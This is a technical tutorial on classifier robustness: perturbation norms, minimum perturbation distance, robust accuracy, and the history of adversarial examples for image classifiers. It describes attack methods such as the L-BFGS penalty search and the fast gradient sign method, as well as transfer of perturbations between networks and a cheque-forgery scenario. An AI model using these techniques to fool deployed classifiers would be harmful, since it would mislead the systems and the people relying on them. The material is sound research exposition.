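# Defining classifier robustness by accuracy, consistency under small changes, and the smallest perturbation that causes an error

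## Classifiers, accuracy and the size of a change

A classifier is a function f that assigns each input x one label from a fixed set. Examples include spam filters, programs that read the amounts on cheques, and programs that distinguish malware from harmless files. Robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when noise or tampering changes its input slightly. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) requires a robust classifier to predict accurately on inputs inside and outside its training set, and to keep its prediction on inputs near the ones it classifies well.

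Accuracy and consistency under small changes do not imply each other. A program that labels every image a 7 is perfectly consistent, but it is right only one time in ten on an even mix of digits. Defining consistency also requires defining when two images are "near" each other, which takes some geometry.

### From an image to a label

MNIST, a standard collection for programs that read handwritten digits, holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels. A program receives each image as a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel. Each MNIST image is therefore a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and a slightly different image is a point close by. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scale each number to lie between 0 and 1, and every distance between images depends on this scale.

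A neural network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies some simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Out of the last layer come ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. These scores, known as logits, can be of any size and either sign. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

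pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₀) + … + exp(z₉))

Suppose there were only three classes, with a logit of 2 for "3", 1 for "8" and 0 for "5". The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is "3" because that class has the highest probability.

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the label depends only on which logit is largest. A high probability is therefore a poor guide to how much an image can change before its label does. Doubling every logit the network produces raises the 0.67 probability to 0.87 but leaves the label of every possible image the same.

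### Accuracy and what it assumes

The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates a training stage from a deployment stage in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct labels low probability. Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the classifier labels correctly. Test accuracy is the same measure on held-out examples from the same source. People usually quote test accuracy because a network with enough weights can memorise its training set.

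Test accuracy predicts how the classifier will do in use only if future inputs come from the same probability distribution as the training inputs. For example, recognisers trained and validated on digits handwritten by US census workers got fewer than 1% of those digits wrong, but about 10% of digits written by high-school students. MNIST combines digits from these two older collections, half from each, in both its training set and its test set, so the two sets have the same distribution.

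Someone who tampers with inputs violates the assumption deliberately. Papernot and colleagues point out that such inputs need not occur in nature, because they are designed to break what the classifier has learned. Ten thousand test images are only points in a space of 784 dimensions, and a classifier can score highly on them while behaving in almost any way at the points in between.

### Measuring a change

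A perturbation is a change δ added to an input x, giving x + δ. For a digit it is another list of 784 numbers, most of which may be zero. A norm is a rule that turns this list into a single size, and four are in common use:

- L0 is the number of coordinates that change. (For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three values differs.)
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
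- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest single change.

The formula (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) gives L1 when p = 1 and L2 when p = 2, and L∞ is its limit as p goes to infinity. L0 is called a norm but isn't strictly one, because doubling a change would have to double its norm, and it doesn't change the L0 count.

A three-by-three image shows a vertical stroke down the middle. Pixel values run from 0 for blank to 1 for full ink, so the image is (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) row by row. A smudge fades the centre pixel from 1 to 0.4 and the top pixel of the stroke from 1 to 0.7, and darkens the pixel to the left of the centre from 0 to 0.2. A haze instead moves every pixel of the original image by 0.1 towards grey.

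| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudge | 3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Haze | 9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The haze is three times the size of the smudge in L0 but only a sixth of its size in L∞. The gap between norms widens with the number of pixels. On a full MNIST image, the same haze measures 0.1 in L∞, 2.8 in L2 and 78.4 in L1, whereas turning one pixel from blank to full ink measures 1 in every norm.

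The right norm depends on the kind of change being measured. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of methods for proving robustness, Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) consider L0 useful for changes confined to one region of the image, L1 and L2 for the accumulated effect of a change, and L∞ for limiting how much any pixel may change. Carlini and Wagner write that no distance metric perfectly measures how similar images look to people, and they leave the search for a good one to later work.

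### The decision boundary and the nearest mistake

A classifier divides the input space into regions, each with its own label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label switches. For a network, these are the points where the two highest logits tie. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. NIST notes that the change to an image may be too small for a person to notice, and that people still recognise the original class. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a forger who could alter the digits on a cheque so that a network reads a larger amount than the writer wrote.

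How much alteration would that take? The minimum perturbation Δ(x) is the size of the smallest change that gives the input a different label:

Δ(x) = min ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, call Δ(x) the robustness of the classifier at the point x. It is the distance from x to the decision boundary, so no change smaller than Δ(x) alters the label, whatever its direction. This is a far stronger property than keeping the same label under a few thousand random changes of the same size.

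The definition compares the new label with the old one and ignores whether the old one was right. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) separates this "prediction-change" distance from two others: the distance to a label that differs from the true label of the original input, and the distance to a label that differs from the true label of the changed input. The three distances are the same for a correctly labelled 3 if the changes are too small to make it another digit. They differ for images the classifier already gets wrong. Such an image may be far from the boundary, so Δ(x) is large, but its distance to an error is zero. Carlini and Wagner likewise note that if a classifier is right 80% of the time, the easiest attack needs a change of 0 in the other 20% of cases. The distances also differ when a change is so large that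 any reader would see the 3 as an 8, because a new label is then correct.

Robust accuracy combines accuracy and consistency under small changes in one number. At a budget ε, it is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compute it by counting the inputs whose smallest error-causing perturbation is larger than ε. The size of that perturbation is Δ(x) if the classifier labels the unperturbed input x correctly and 0 if it does not, so inputs that are already mislabelled are never counted.

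Suppose a classifier mislabels one of five images, and the other four have minimum perturbations of 0.05, 0.12, 0.2 and 0.4 in L∞. Ordinary accuracy, which is robust accuracy at ε = 0, is 80%. At ε = 0.1, a perturbation can also cause an error on the first of the four, so robust accuracy is 60%. At ε = 0.3, only the last image is still classified correctly under every allowed perturbation, so robust accuracy is 20%. Robust accuracy can't rise as ε grows. Zhao (2026) similarly states in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that the robust risk, meaning the probability that some allowed perturbation produces a wrong label, is never below the ordinary error rate.

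Meng and colleagues warn that a negligible perturbation budget may fail to reflect a network's real robustness, while a very large one allows changes that make a different label reasonable.

### A case with an exact answer

For most classifiers Δ(x) is hard to compute. For a linear one it takes a line of algebra. Let there be two classes, and let the label depend on the sign of

g(x) = w·x + b

where w is a list of weights, w·x is the sum of each weight times its coordinate, and b is a constant. The decision boundary is the set where g(x) = 0: a straight line in two dimensions, a flat plane in three.

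Adding δ to the input changes the score by exactly w·δ. To reach the boundary, then, the perturbation must satisfy w·δ = −g(x). Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of products, limits how far a perturbation of a given size can move the score:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The L_q norm is the dual of the L_p norm. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L∞ are duals of each other. Any perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has size at least |g(x)| / ‖w‖_q.

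That is only a lower limit, but in each norm some perturbation attains it. In L2 the best move is straight along the direction of w, so that it meets the boundary at a right angle. In L∞ every coordinate may move by the same allowance at no extra cost, so the best perturbation uses the full allowance everywhere, each coordinate in whichever direction brings the score nearer to zero. In L1 the coordinates compete for a single allowance, and all of it should go to the coordinate with the largest weight. Hence

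Δ(x) = |g(x)| / ‖w‖_q

The formula predates the study of adversarial examples. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, used a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm to find planes that separate two sets of points while minimizing the total distance from misclassified points to the plane.

Now take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input x = (3, 4), with coordinates free to take any value. The score is g(x) = 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The L2 norm of w is 5, its L1 norm is 7 and its L∞ norm is 4. The distance to the boundary is therefore 20/5 = 4 in L2, 20/7 or about 2.86 in L∞, and 20/4 = 5 in L1. Here are the perturbations that achieve these distances, each measured in all three norms:

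| Norm to minimise | Perturbation δ | L1 size | L2 size | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0, −5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| L2 | (−2.4, −3.2) | 5.6 | 4 | 3.2 |
| L∞ | (−2.86, −2.86) | 5.71 | 4.04 | 2.86 |

(L0 falls outside the formula. Its answer is 1, because changing the second coordinate alone is enough.)

Each of these perturbations only reaches the boundary, where the score is zero and neither label is favoured, so changing the label takes a slightly larger perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues enlarge the perturbations they find by 2%, which in this example would lower the score from 0 to −0.4. Strictly speaking, Δ(x) is the lower limit that the sizes of successful perturbations can approach.

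One classifier and one input have produced three distances, all of them correct, so a statement that a classifier "withstands changes up to 4" is incomplete unless it names the norm. Changing the norm can also reverse which of two classifiers is more robust. A second classifier, with w = (5, 0) and b = 5, ignores the second coordinate. It also gives x = (3, 4) a score of 20, and its distance is 4 in all three norms. The two classifiers therefore tie in L2, but the second is more robust in L∞ (4 against 2.86) and the first is more robust in L1 (5 against 4). Scionis and colleagues caution that the same may happen with trained networks, where a model that withstands changes spread thinly over the whole input might be substantially weaker against changes concentrated in a few coordinates.

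With ten classes and linear scores, we compute one distance for each of the nine rival labels. The difference between the winning score and a rival's score is a linear function of the input, and the boundary between the two classes is where it equals zero. Δ(x) is the smallest of the nine distances from x to these boundaries. The class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary, because a lower-scoring class can be nearer if its score difference shrinks faster as the input changes.

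In a deep network, the scores are no longer linear in the input. The boundary bends, the effective weights vary with the input, and there is no closed formula for the distance to the boundary.

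## Accurate networks fooled by small changes, 2013 to 2014

By 2013 deep networks, which have many layers, gave the best results in recognising speech and objects in photographs. Researchers explaining this success assumed that a network that does well on new images also correctly classifies images very close to the ones it learned from. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found it false.

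The belief was reasonable because a deep network can recognise a car from an unfamiliar angle, even though that photograph is far in pixel space from any car in the training set. It would be odd if the same network failed on a training photograph plus a change too faint to see. The belief implied that the minimum perturbation, Δ(x), should be large for any image that an accurate network labels correctly.

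People were deliberately evading classifiers years before 2013. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, describe attacks on linear spam filters and countermeasures from before 2010. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, presented a gradient-based attack on support vector machines and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues coined the name "adversarial examples" and found them for some of the most accurate networks of the day, using changes that people could hardly see.

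### Searching for the smallest change

Given an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues wanted the nearest image that the network labels l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here r is the perturbation and m is the number of pixel values. The second condition keeps every pixel between blank and full ink. Solving the problem for each of the nine wrong digits and taking the smallest perturbation would give Δ(x) in L2, restricted to valid images.

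An exact solution is hard to find. The condition f(x + r) = l is either met or not, so checking it doesn't show how close a failed candidate came. The network's loss measures this closeness, because it falls smoothly as the probability of l rises. But the loss is not a convex function of the pixels. It can have many local minima, and a search that only takes steps that reduce the loss may stop at one that is not the lowest.

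Szegedy and colleagues therefore settled for an approximation, known as a penalty method. They replaced the all-or-nothing condition with a term in the quantity to minimise:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The constant c sets how heavily the method penalises the size of the change r. If c is very high, the best r is close to zero and the label doesn't change. If c is very low, the label becomes l but the image changes more than necessary. So the method tries a series of values to find the largest c that still changes the label to l. (Szegedy and colleagues call this the minimum c, but a higher c gives a smaller change.) For each c, an optimiser called L-BFGS looks for the best r, using successive gradients to estimate how the function curves and choose its steps.

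With a convex loss, the method would find the exact answer, but with a network it finds an r that works and may not be the shortest. The "minimum" distances that follow are therefore upper bounds on Δ(x).

### Error rates and distances on MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues report distance as distortion, the root mean square change per pixel:

distortion = √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n)

where x′ is the altered image and n is 784 for MNIST. This is the L2 length divided by √784, or 28. Dividing by √n makes it possible to compare images with different numbers of pixels.

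They trained six classifiers. Three were linear, with a softmax on top, and differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Two were networks with two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each. The last was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with a classifier attached. The distortion column gives the average change needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to 0%.

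| Classifier | Training error | Test error | Average minimum distortion | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, decay 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, decay 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Linear, decay 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| 100-100-10 network | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| 200-200-10 network | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder, 400 units | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

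The 100-100-10 network makes about a twelfth as many test errors as the linear classifier with the heaviest decay, but a change less than half as large is enough to make it misclassify an input. Choosing between the two by test error alone would favor the one that is easier to fool.

Accuracy doesn't consistently predict how much distortion is needed to fool a classifier, though. The linear classifier with the lightest decay is wrong on 7.4% of test images and needs a distortion of only 0.062, while the autoencoder is wrong on 1.9% and needs 0.086. The results show that a low error rate doesn't guarantee a large distance to the nearest error, but six classifiers on one dataset can't establish that greater accuracy requires less robustness.

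Among the linear classifiers, heavier weight decay goes with larger distances. Decay must change the direction of the weights as well as their size, because shrinking every weight and the constant by the same factor also shrinks the score and leaves the distance to the boundary unchanged. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found such a change in direction in support vector machines, which are also linear in their simplest form. As they strengthened the penalty on large weights, the boundary turned towards the plane midway between the average images of the two classes.

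Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with 300 adversarial examples per classifier. The broad pattern was the same, but his distances are larger throughout (0.086 for a 100-100-10 network and 0.278 for the linear classifier with the heaviest decay). Not much should be read into the absolute numbers, because they depend on the training run and on how well the search went. Bell also added nine convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Their accuracy ranged from 95.9% to 99.2%, so the worst made about five times as many errors as the best, but the distortion was between 0.09 and 0.12 for all of them.

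Even smaller changes can fool a network that classifies photographs. Szegedy and colleagues made 64 adversarial examples for AlexNet, which had won the main image-recognition contest in 2012. Their average distortion was 0.0065, less than two brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit image (about 0.004 each). Changes of this size made AlexNet label pictures of quite different things as ostriches.

Higher accuracy has not removed the problem since. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that a conventionally trained network correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its robust accuracy is 0% when each pixel value may change by up to 8/255, or about 0.03.

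### Random noise and other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether random changes would also fool these networks by adding Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by an independent random amount. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either of the two-hidden-layer networks, though it was larger than the adversarial changes for both. At 0.3, about five times the adversarial size, they were wrong on 5% and 4.3% of images. Even at 1, when the digits are barely readable, they labeled about half of the images correctly. Adversarial errors evidently depend on the direction of the change, which researchers later made precise by formally comparing random and worst-case noise.

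Overfitting was another possible explanation. A network with 0% training error may have memorised quirks of its training images, and the adversarial changes might exploit those quirks. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images. They trained networks A and B, which differ in the sizes of their layers, on one half, and network C, built like A, on the other. Then they altered test images to fool one network and tested the other two on them.

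At the smallest size that fooled A, the altered images fooled B 26.2% of the time and C only 5.9% of the time. The ordinary test error of each network is about 2%, so the effect on C is real but modest. It became much stronger when Szegedy and colleagues stretched the same changes to a distortion of 0.1:

| Change, at distortion 0.1 | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made to fool A | 100% | 98% | 43% |
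| Made to fool B | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made to fool C | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Changes aimed at A caused errors in C sixteen times as often as noise did, even though C never saw A's 30,000 training images. If A's mistakes came from quirks of those images, the changes should have affected C about as much as noise. Simple overfitting therefore can't fully explain the errors. But the two halves of the data came from the same source, and A and C learned by the same procedure, so the experiment leaves open whether the shared weakness lies in the data or in the way networks learn from it.

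Transfer was not universal either. Changes made to fool the 100-100-10 network in the main experiment were too small to affect the linear classifier with the heaviest weight decay. Its error was 21.1%, practically the same as on unaltered training images.

### Why accuracy puts no lower limit on Δ(x)

No accuracy score on a finite sample, not even 100%, implies any positive lower bound on Δ(x). Suppose a classifier f is right on every example in a finite training set and a finite test set. For any distance η > 0, we can pick a point less than η away from each example that is in neither set. A new classifier that gives a wrong label at those points and agrees with f everywhere else still has perfect accuracy on both sets, but its Δ(x) is below η for every example.

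Two different 8-bit images must differ by at least one brightness step in one pixel. This sets a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that can cause an error, but the bound is too small to be useful. MNIST has 70,000 examples, while about 10 to the power 1,888 different 8-bit images of the same size are possible, which leaves plenty of room for errors between the examples.

Random testing almost never finds such errors. If a classifier has a one in a million chance of mislabelling a random image, a test set of 10,000 random images has a 99% chance of containing no errors. Each of those images may still be close to one that the classifier mislabels, because a set of inputs can have a tiny total probability and still contain points near every input. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples form such a set, and compared them to the rational numbers. Tanay and Griffin used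 this comparison to construct a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers, labelling irrational numbers correctly and rational numbers wrongly. A real number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes every random test, even though there are mislabelled numbers arbitrarily close to every number.

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, give one possible mechanism by which training could produce an accurate classifier that small changes can fool. If some training labels are wrong and a classifier fits all the training data exactly, it must be wrong at each mislabelled example and in a small region around it. Belkin and colleagues prove that as the training set grows, these regions come within any chosen distance of every input. If the classifier's accuracy also approaches the best possible, the total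 probability of these regions shrinks to zero. The theorem assumes that wrong labels can occur everywhere, and it describes a limit as the data grow. Filling a 784-dimensional space that densely would take far more images than anyone has. The theorem therefore shows how high accuracy and nearby errors can coexist, but it does not explain the distances in the MNIST table.

A tilted boundary can also make an accurate classifier easy to fool, even without pockets. Let each input have two coordinates. The first is −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and the second is always 0. A linear classifier with weights (1, k) and no constant gives scores of −1 and +1 whatever k is, so it is always right. Each input's L2 distance to the boundary is 1/√(1 + k²), which is 1 when k = 0, about 0.1 when k = 10 and about 0.01 when k = 100. The data never vary along the second coordinate, so the weight on it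 doesn't affect accuracy, but an attacker can change that coordinate. On MNIST, the corner pixels are blank in practically every image and could act like this second coordinate.

The effect also occurs when the data vary slightly in the unused direction. Tanay and Griffin work through an example where the variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of inputs, but it cuts the typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) demonstrated the effect on real digits, using a series of linear classifiers that separate 3s from 7s. All performed the same on natural images, but each further tilt made them more vulnerable to small changes.

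Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* that ordinary training minimises the average loss over examples from a distribution and takes no account of an adversary. They conclude that the vulnerability of the resulting classifiers is not surprising.

### Many small changes that add up

A year after the first results, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small changes fool networks because networks behave too much like linear functions. They rejected the idea that the misclassified inputs lie in scattered pockets of the input space.

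Take the linear score g(x) = w·x + b again, and let each pixel change by at most ε. The worst change in L∞ uses that full allowance at every pixel, so it shifts the score by

w·(ε sign(w)) = ε Σ|wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁

If the weights have average magnitude m and the image has n pixels, the score shifts by εmn. This shift grows in proportion to n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

Suppose a classifier for 784-pixel images has weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and an image has a score of 4. The L1 norm of the weights is 78.4. Moving every pixel by 0.06 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 0.06 × 78.4, or about 4.7, and flips the label. This ignores pixels that can't move because they are already at 0 or 1. Each pixel contributes at most 0.006. If the changes had random signs, their contributions would mostly cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.17. With only 100 pixels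 and weights of the same size, the largest shift would be 0.6, too little to change the label.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. At ε = 0.25, its error rose to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits.

For a deep network the weights in the formula have no exact counterpart, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which describes how the loss responds to very small changes. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's signs. At ε = 0.25 it produced 89.4% errors in a network with maxout units (each outputs the largest of several linear functions), and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. Such a crude step should often fail if networks were strongly curved near their inputs, so its success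 is evidence about the shape of the function. It is weaker evidence about Δ(x), because the distortion of 0.25 is about four times what the L-BFGS search needed for the networks in the MNIST table.

The linear view also explains transfer, whereas the rational-number picture does not easily explain why separately trained networks would have the same tiny pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues followed a network's logits along the gradient-sign direction and found that they changed in nearly straight lines, and that the network gave wrong labels over long unbroken stretches. A change therefore only has to point in roughly the right direction, so it can work on many networks if they have learned similar weights for the same task. When the maxout network and a plain linear classifier both mislabelled an altered image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Averaging the outputs of twelve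 separately trained networks helped little, and the combination still mislabelled 91.1% of the examples designed to fool it.

Tanay and Griffin objected to this argument because more pixels let the perturbation shift the score further but usually raise the score itself too, and Δ(x) depends on the ratio of the two. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. The distortion needed to make the classifier get 99% of the test digits wrong was almost the same, 0.164 on the small images and 0.155 on the large ones, which have about fifty times as many pixels. They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Both classes have random noise in the left half of the image, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the noise, so an image crosses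 its boundary only if the right half is turned visibly grey.

The number of pixels, n, matters when the score grows more slowly than n, which depends on how the weights relate to the images. In the enlarged digits, the weights still match the strokes, and the score grows as fast as n. When the weights are drawn at random, most of their contributions cancel, so the score grows only like √n and the L2 distance from x to the boundary is typically about ‖x‖/√n. This is ‖x‖/28 for an MNIST image and about ‖x‖/388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, the distance is also of this order for convolutional networks with random weights, and that a single gradient step is enough to cross the boundary.

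Trained networks lie somewhere between random weights and a perfect match, but neither argument determines where. Salvatore and colleagues still list local linearity as one of several competing explanations, alongside later ones based on the features networks learn or the geometry of high-dimensional data.

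## Robustness defined as accuracy plus consistent prediction nearby, 2015 to 2018

Szegedy and colleagues listed error rates and average distances side by side, without a theory of how one might limit the other. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, defined both quantities formally and proved limits that connect them. They consider two classes, 1 and −1, and a classifier whose label is the sign of a score f(x). Its risk R(f) is the probability that it mislabels an input drawn from the data distribution μ, which is 1 minus the accuracy. Its robustness is the average minimum perturbation:

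ρ(f) = E_μ[Δ(x)]

Here E_μ stands for the mean over inputs drawn from μ, and Δ(x) is the L2 distance from x to the decision boundary.

Unlike risk, ρ does not depend on the true labels. Replacing every true label with a coin flip would bring any classifier's risk to about 50% but leave its ρ unchanged. ρ also differs from the margin that support vector machines maximise, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. One training image on the boundary reduces the margin to zero but hardly affects ρ when it is averaged over thousands of images.

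### Two ways to recognise a line

Fawzi and colleagues show how much risk and robustness can differ using images of √d by √d pixels, d in total. Each image has a straight line, one pixel wide, in full ink on a blank background. The line is vertical in class 1 and horizontal in class −1. Every pixel value is also higher by a small amount a in the vertical images and lower by a in the horizontal ones. A classifier can therefore separate the classes by the direction of the line or by the total amount of ink.

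A linear classifier can use the ink:

f(x) = (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d − 1

The line has √d pixels, so it adds 1 to the first term, and the −1 cancels it. The offset leaves a score of a√d for every vertical line and −a√d for every horizontal one. The classifier is always right, so its risk is zero. Its weights have an L2 norm of 1, so each image's distance to the boundary equals the absolute value of its score, and ρ = a√d.

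For images the size of MNIST digits (d = 784) and a = 0.001, ρ is 0.028. The perturbation that reaches the boundary changes every pixel by 0.001, a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. A vertical-line image and a horizontal-line image differ by about one unit of intensity in each of 54 pixels, so the distance between them is about 7.3. The boundary of this perfectly accurate classifier is therefore about 260 times closer to each image than the nearest image of the other class is.

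### What the class means allow

A better choice of weights would not help. The vertical-line images average to a uniform grey, as do the horizontal-line images, and the two greys differ by only 2a per pixel. Because the score is linear, the score of an average image equals the average of the individual images' scores, so the average scores of the two classes can differ only because of this small difference in grey.

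The same reasoning limits linear classifiers in general. Let m₁ and m₋₁ be the mean inputs of two equally common classes. If a linear classifier with weights w makes no errors, every score has the right sign, and the average distance is

ρ(f) = w·(m₁ − m₋₁) / (2‖w‖₂) ≤ ½‖m₁ − m₋₁‖₂

The inequality holds because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. In the line example, m₁ − m₋₁ has 2a in each of d places, so its length is 2a√d and the limit is a√d, which the ink classifier reaches.

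A misclassified input lowers the difference between the average scores, since its own score has the wrong sign, but it still adds a positive distance to ρ. Fawzi and colleagues correct for this with a second term:

ρ(f) ≤ ½‖m₁ − m₋₁‖₂ + 2M·R(f)

M is the largest L2 length an input can have. This version of the bound applies when the classes are equally common and the classifier has no constant term. With a constant term, the 2 becomes a 4. The bound holds for any training method. Fawzi and colleagues expect the first term to be small in many vision tasks because objects appear in so many positions and shapes that the mean images of two classes look much alike.

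### Why products of pixels help

For 2 by 2 images, Fawzi and colleagues give a quadratic classifier that goes by the direction of the line. Number the pixels down the left column (x₁, x₂) and then down the right column (x₃, x₄). The score is

f(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄

The score is the sum of the products of pixels that share a column, minus the sum of the products of pixels that share a row. It factorises into (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), the product of the differences along the two diagonals. Adding the same amount of ink to every pixel changes neither difference, so the score is 1 for either vertical line and −1 for either horizontal line, whatever a is.

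An image reaches the boundary when one of the differences becomes zero. The smallest perturbation that does this moves both of the difference's pixels by ½ towards each other, and its length is √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71. Applied to a line in the left column, it produces an image halfway between that line and a line in the top row, which a person would also find ambiguous. The linear classifier's ρ on the same images is 2a, or 0.002 when a is 0.001.

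No classifier that labels all four images correctly can do better than about 0.71. The label has to switch somewhere on the straight path from a vertical-line image to a horizontal-line image, so the two images' distances to the boundary add up to at most the distance between them, about 1.41. In the 28 by 28 version, the same argument gives a ceiling of about 3.7. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar of the 56 possible images reaches this ceiling, because a perturbation has to move an image at least halfway to the other class before the label changes. A classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust on this task, and the ink classifier's weakness comes from its restriction to linear scores.

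Products help because they capture a difference that doesn't appear in the class means. With a = 0, the two mean images are identical, but the two pixels of the left column are inked together in half of the vertical-line images and in none of the horizontal-line ones. Fawzi and colleagues prove a second bound for quadratic classifiers, which uses the difference between the average products instead of the difference between the means. For the 2 by 2 images, this upper bound on ρ is about 2, well above the true maximum of 0.71. In the journal version, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2017) caution that they are comparing upper bounds, and that a particular linear classifier may still be more robust than a particular quadratic one.

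### Random noise against the worst case

The same paper explains why the networks of Szegedy and colleagues withstood random noise much larger than the adversarial changes that fooled them. Fawzi and colleagues define robustness to noise by drawing a sphere around x and picking random points on it. The noise radius of x is the largest radius at which at most a small share q of these points get a different label. They prove that for a linear classifier, with q below 1/12, the average noise radius lies between

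√d·ρ / √(2 ln(2/q)) and √d·ρ / √(1 − 12q)

For q = 1% and MNIST-sized images, this is between about 9 and 30 times ρ.

Only the part of a perturbation that points along the weights w changes a linear score. A random perturbation of length η spreads evenly, on average, over d perpendicular directions, so the part along w typically has length η/√d. Random noise must therefore be about √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation to shift the score as far. In high dimensions the part along w is close to normally distributed, which allows a sharper estimate. A normal variable falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean 1% of the time, so the radius for q = 1% is about √d·Δ(x)/2.33. This is 12 times Δ(x) for an MNIST image and 24 times for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values.

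In L2 the factor applies to every linear classifier, because a sphere has no preferred direction. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, obtains the same √d scaling for noise drawn evenly from balls in other norms, provided that the classifier's weights are random. Some condition on the weights is necessary, because the scaling fails for a classifier that reads a single pixel. If noise shifts each pixel independently by an amount drawn evenly from −η to η, it changes the label 1% of the time once η is 2% larger than the L∞ distance to the boundary, which is the size of the smallest successful attack.

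*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extends the analysis to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries do not curve too sharply. It also adds an intermediate case, semi-random noise, in which an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. If the boundary is flat, the part of w inside this subspace typically has √(m/d) times the length of w, so the attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times the minimum. For example, an attacker who controls 49 random directions out of 784 needs a perturbation about four times as long as an attacker who controls all of them.

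### Digits and photographs

Fawzi and colleagues tested the theory on support vector machines trained to distinguish 4s from 5s in MNIST and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They scaled every image to an L2 length of 1 and estimated Δ(x) on the training images with a penalty method like that of Szegedy and colleagues, so the values of ρ are again upper bounds. The noise radius is for q = 1%. The Gaussian-kernel classifiers in the last two rows compute their scores from an input's distances to training images, and a narrower kernel makes the classifier more flexible.

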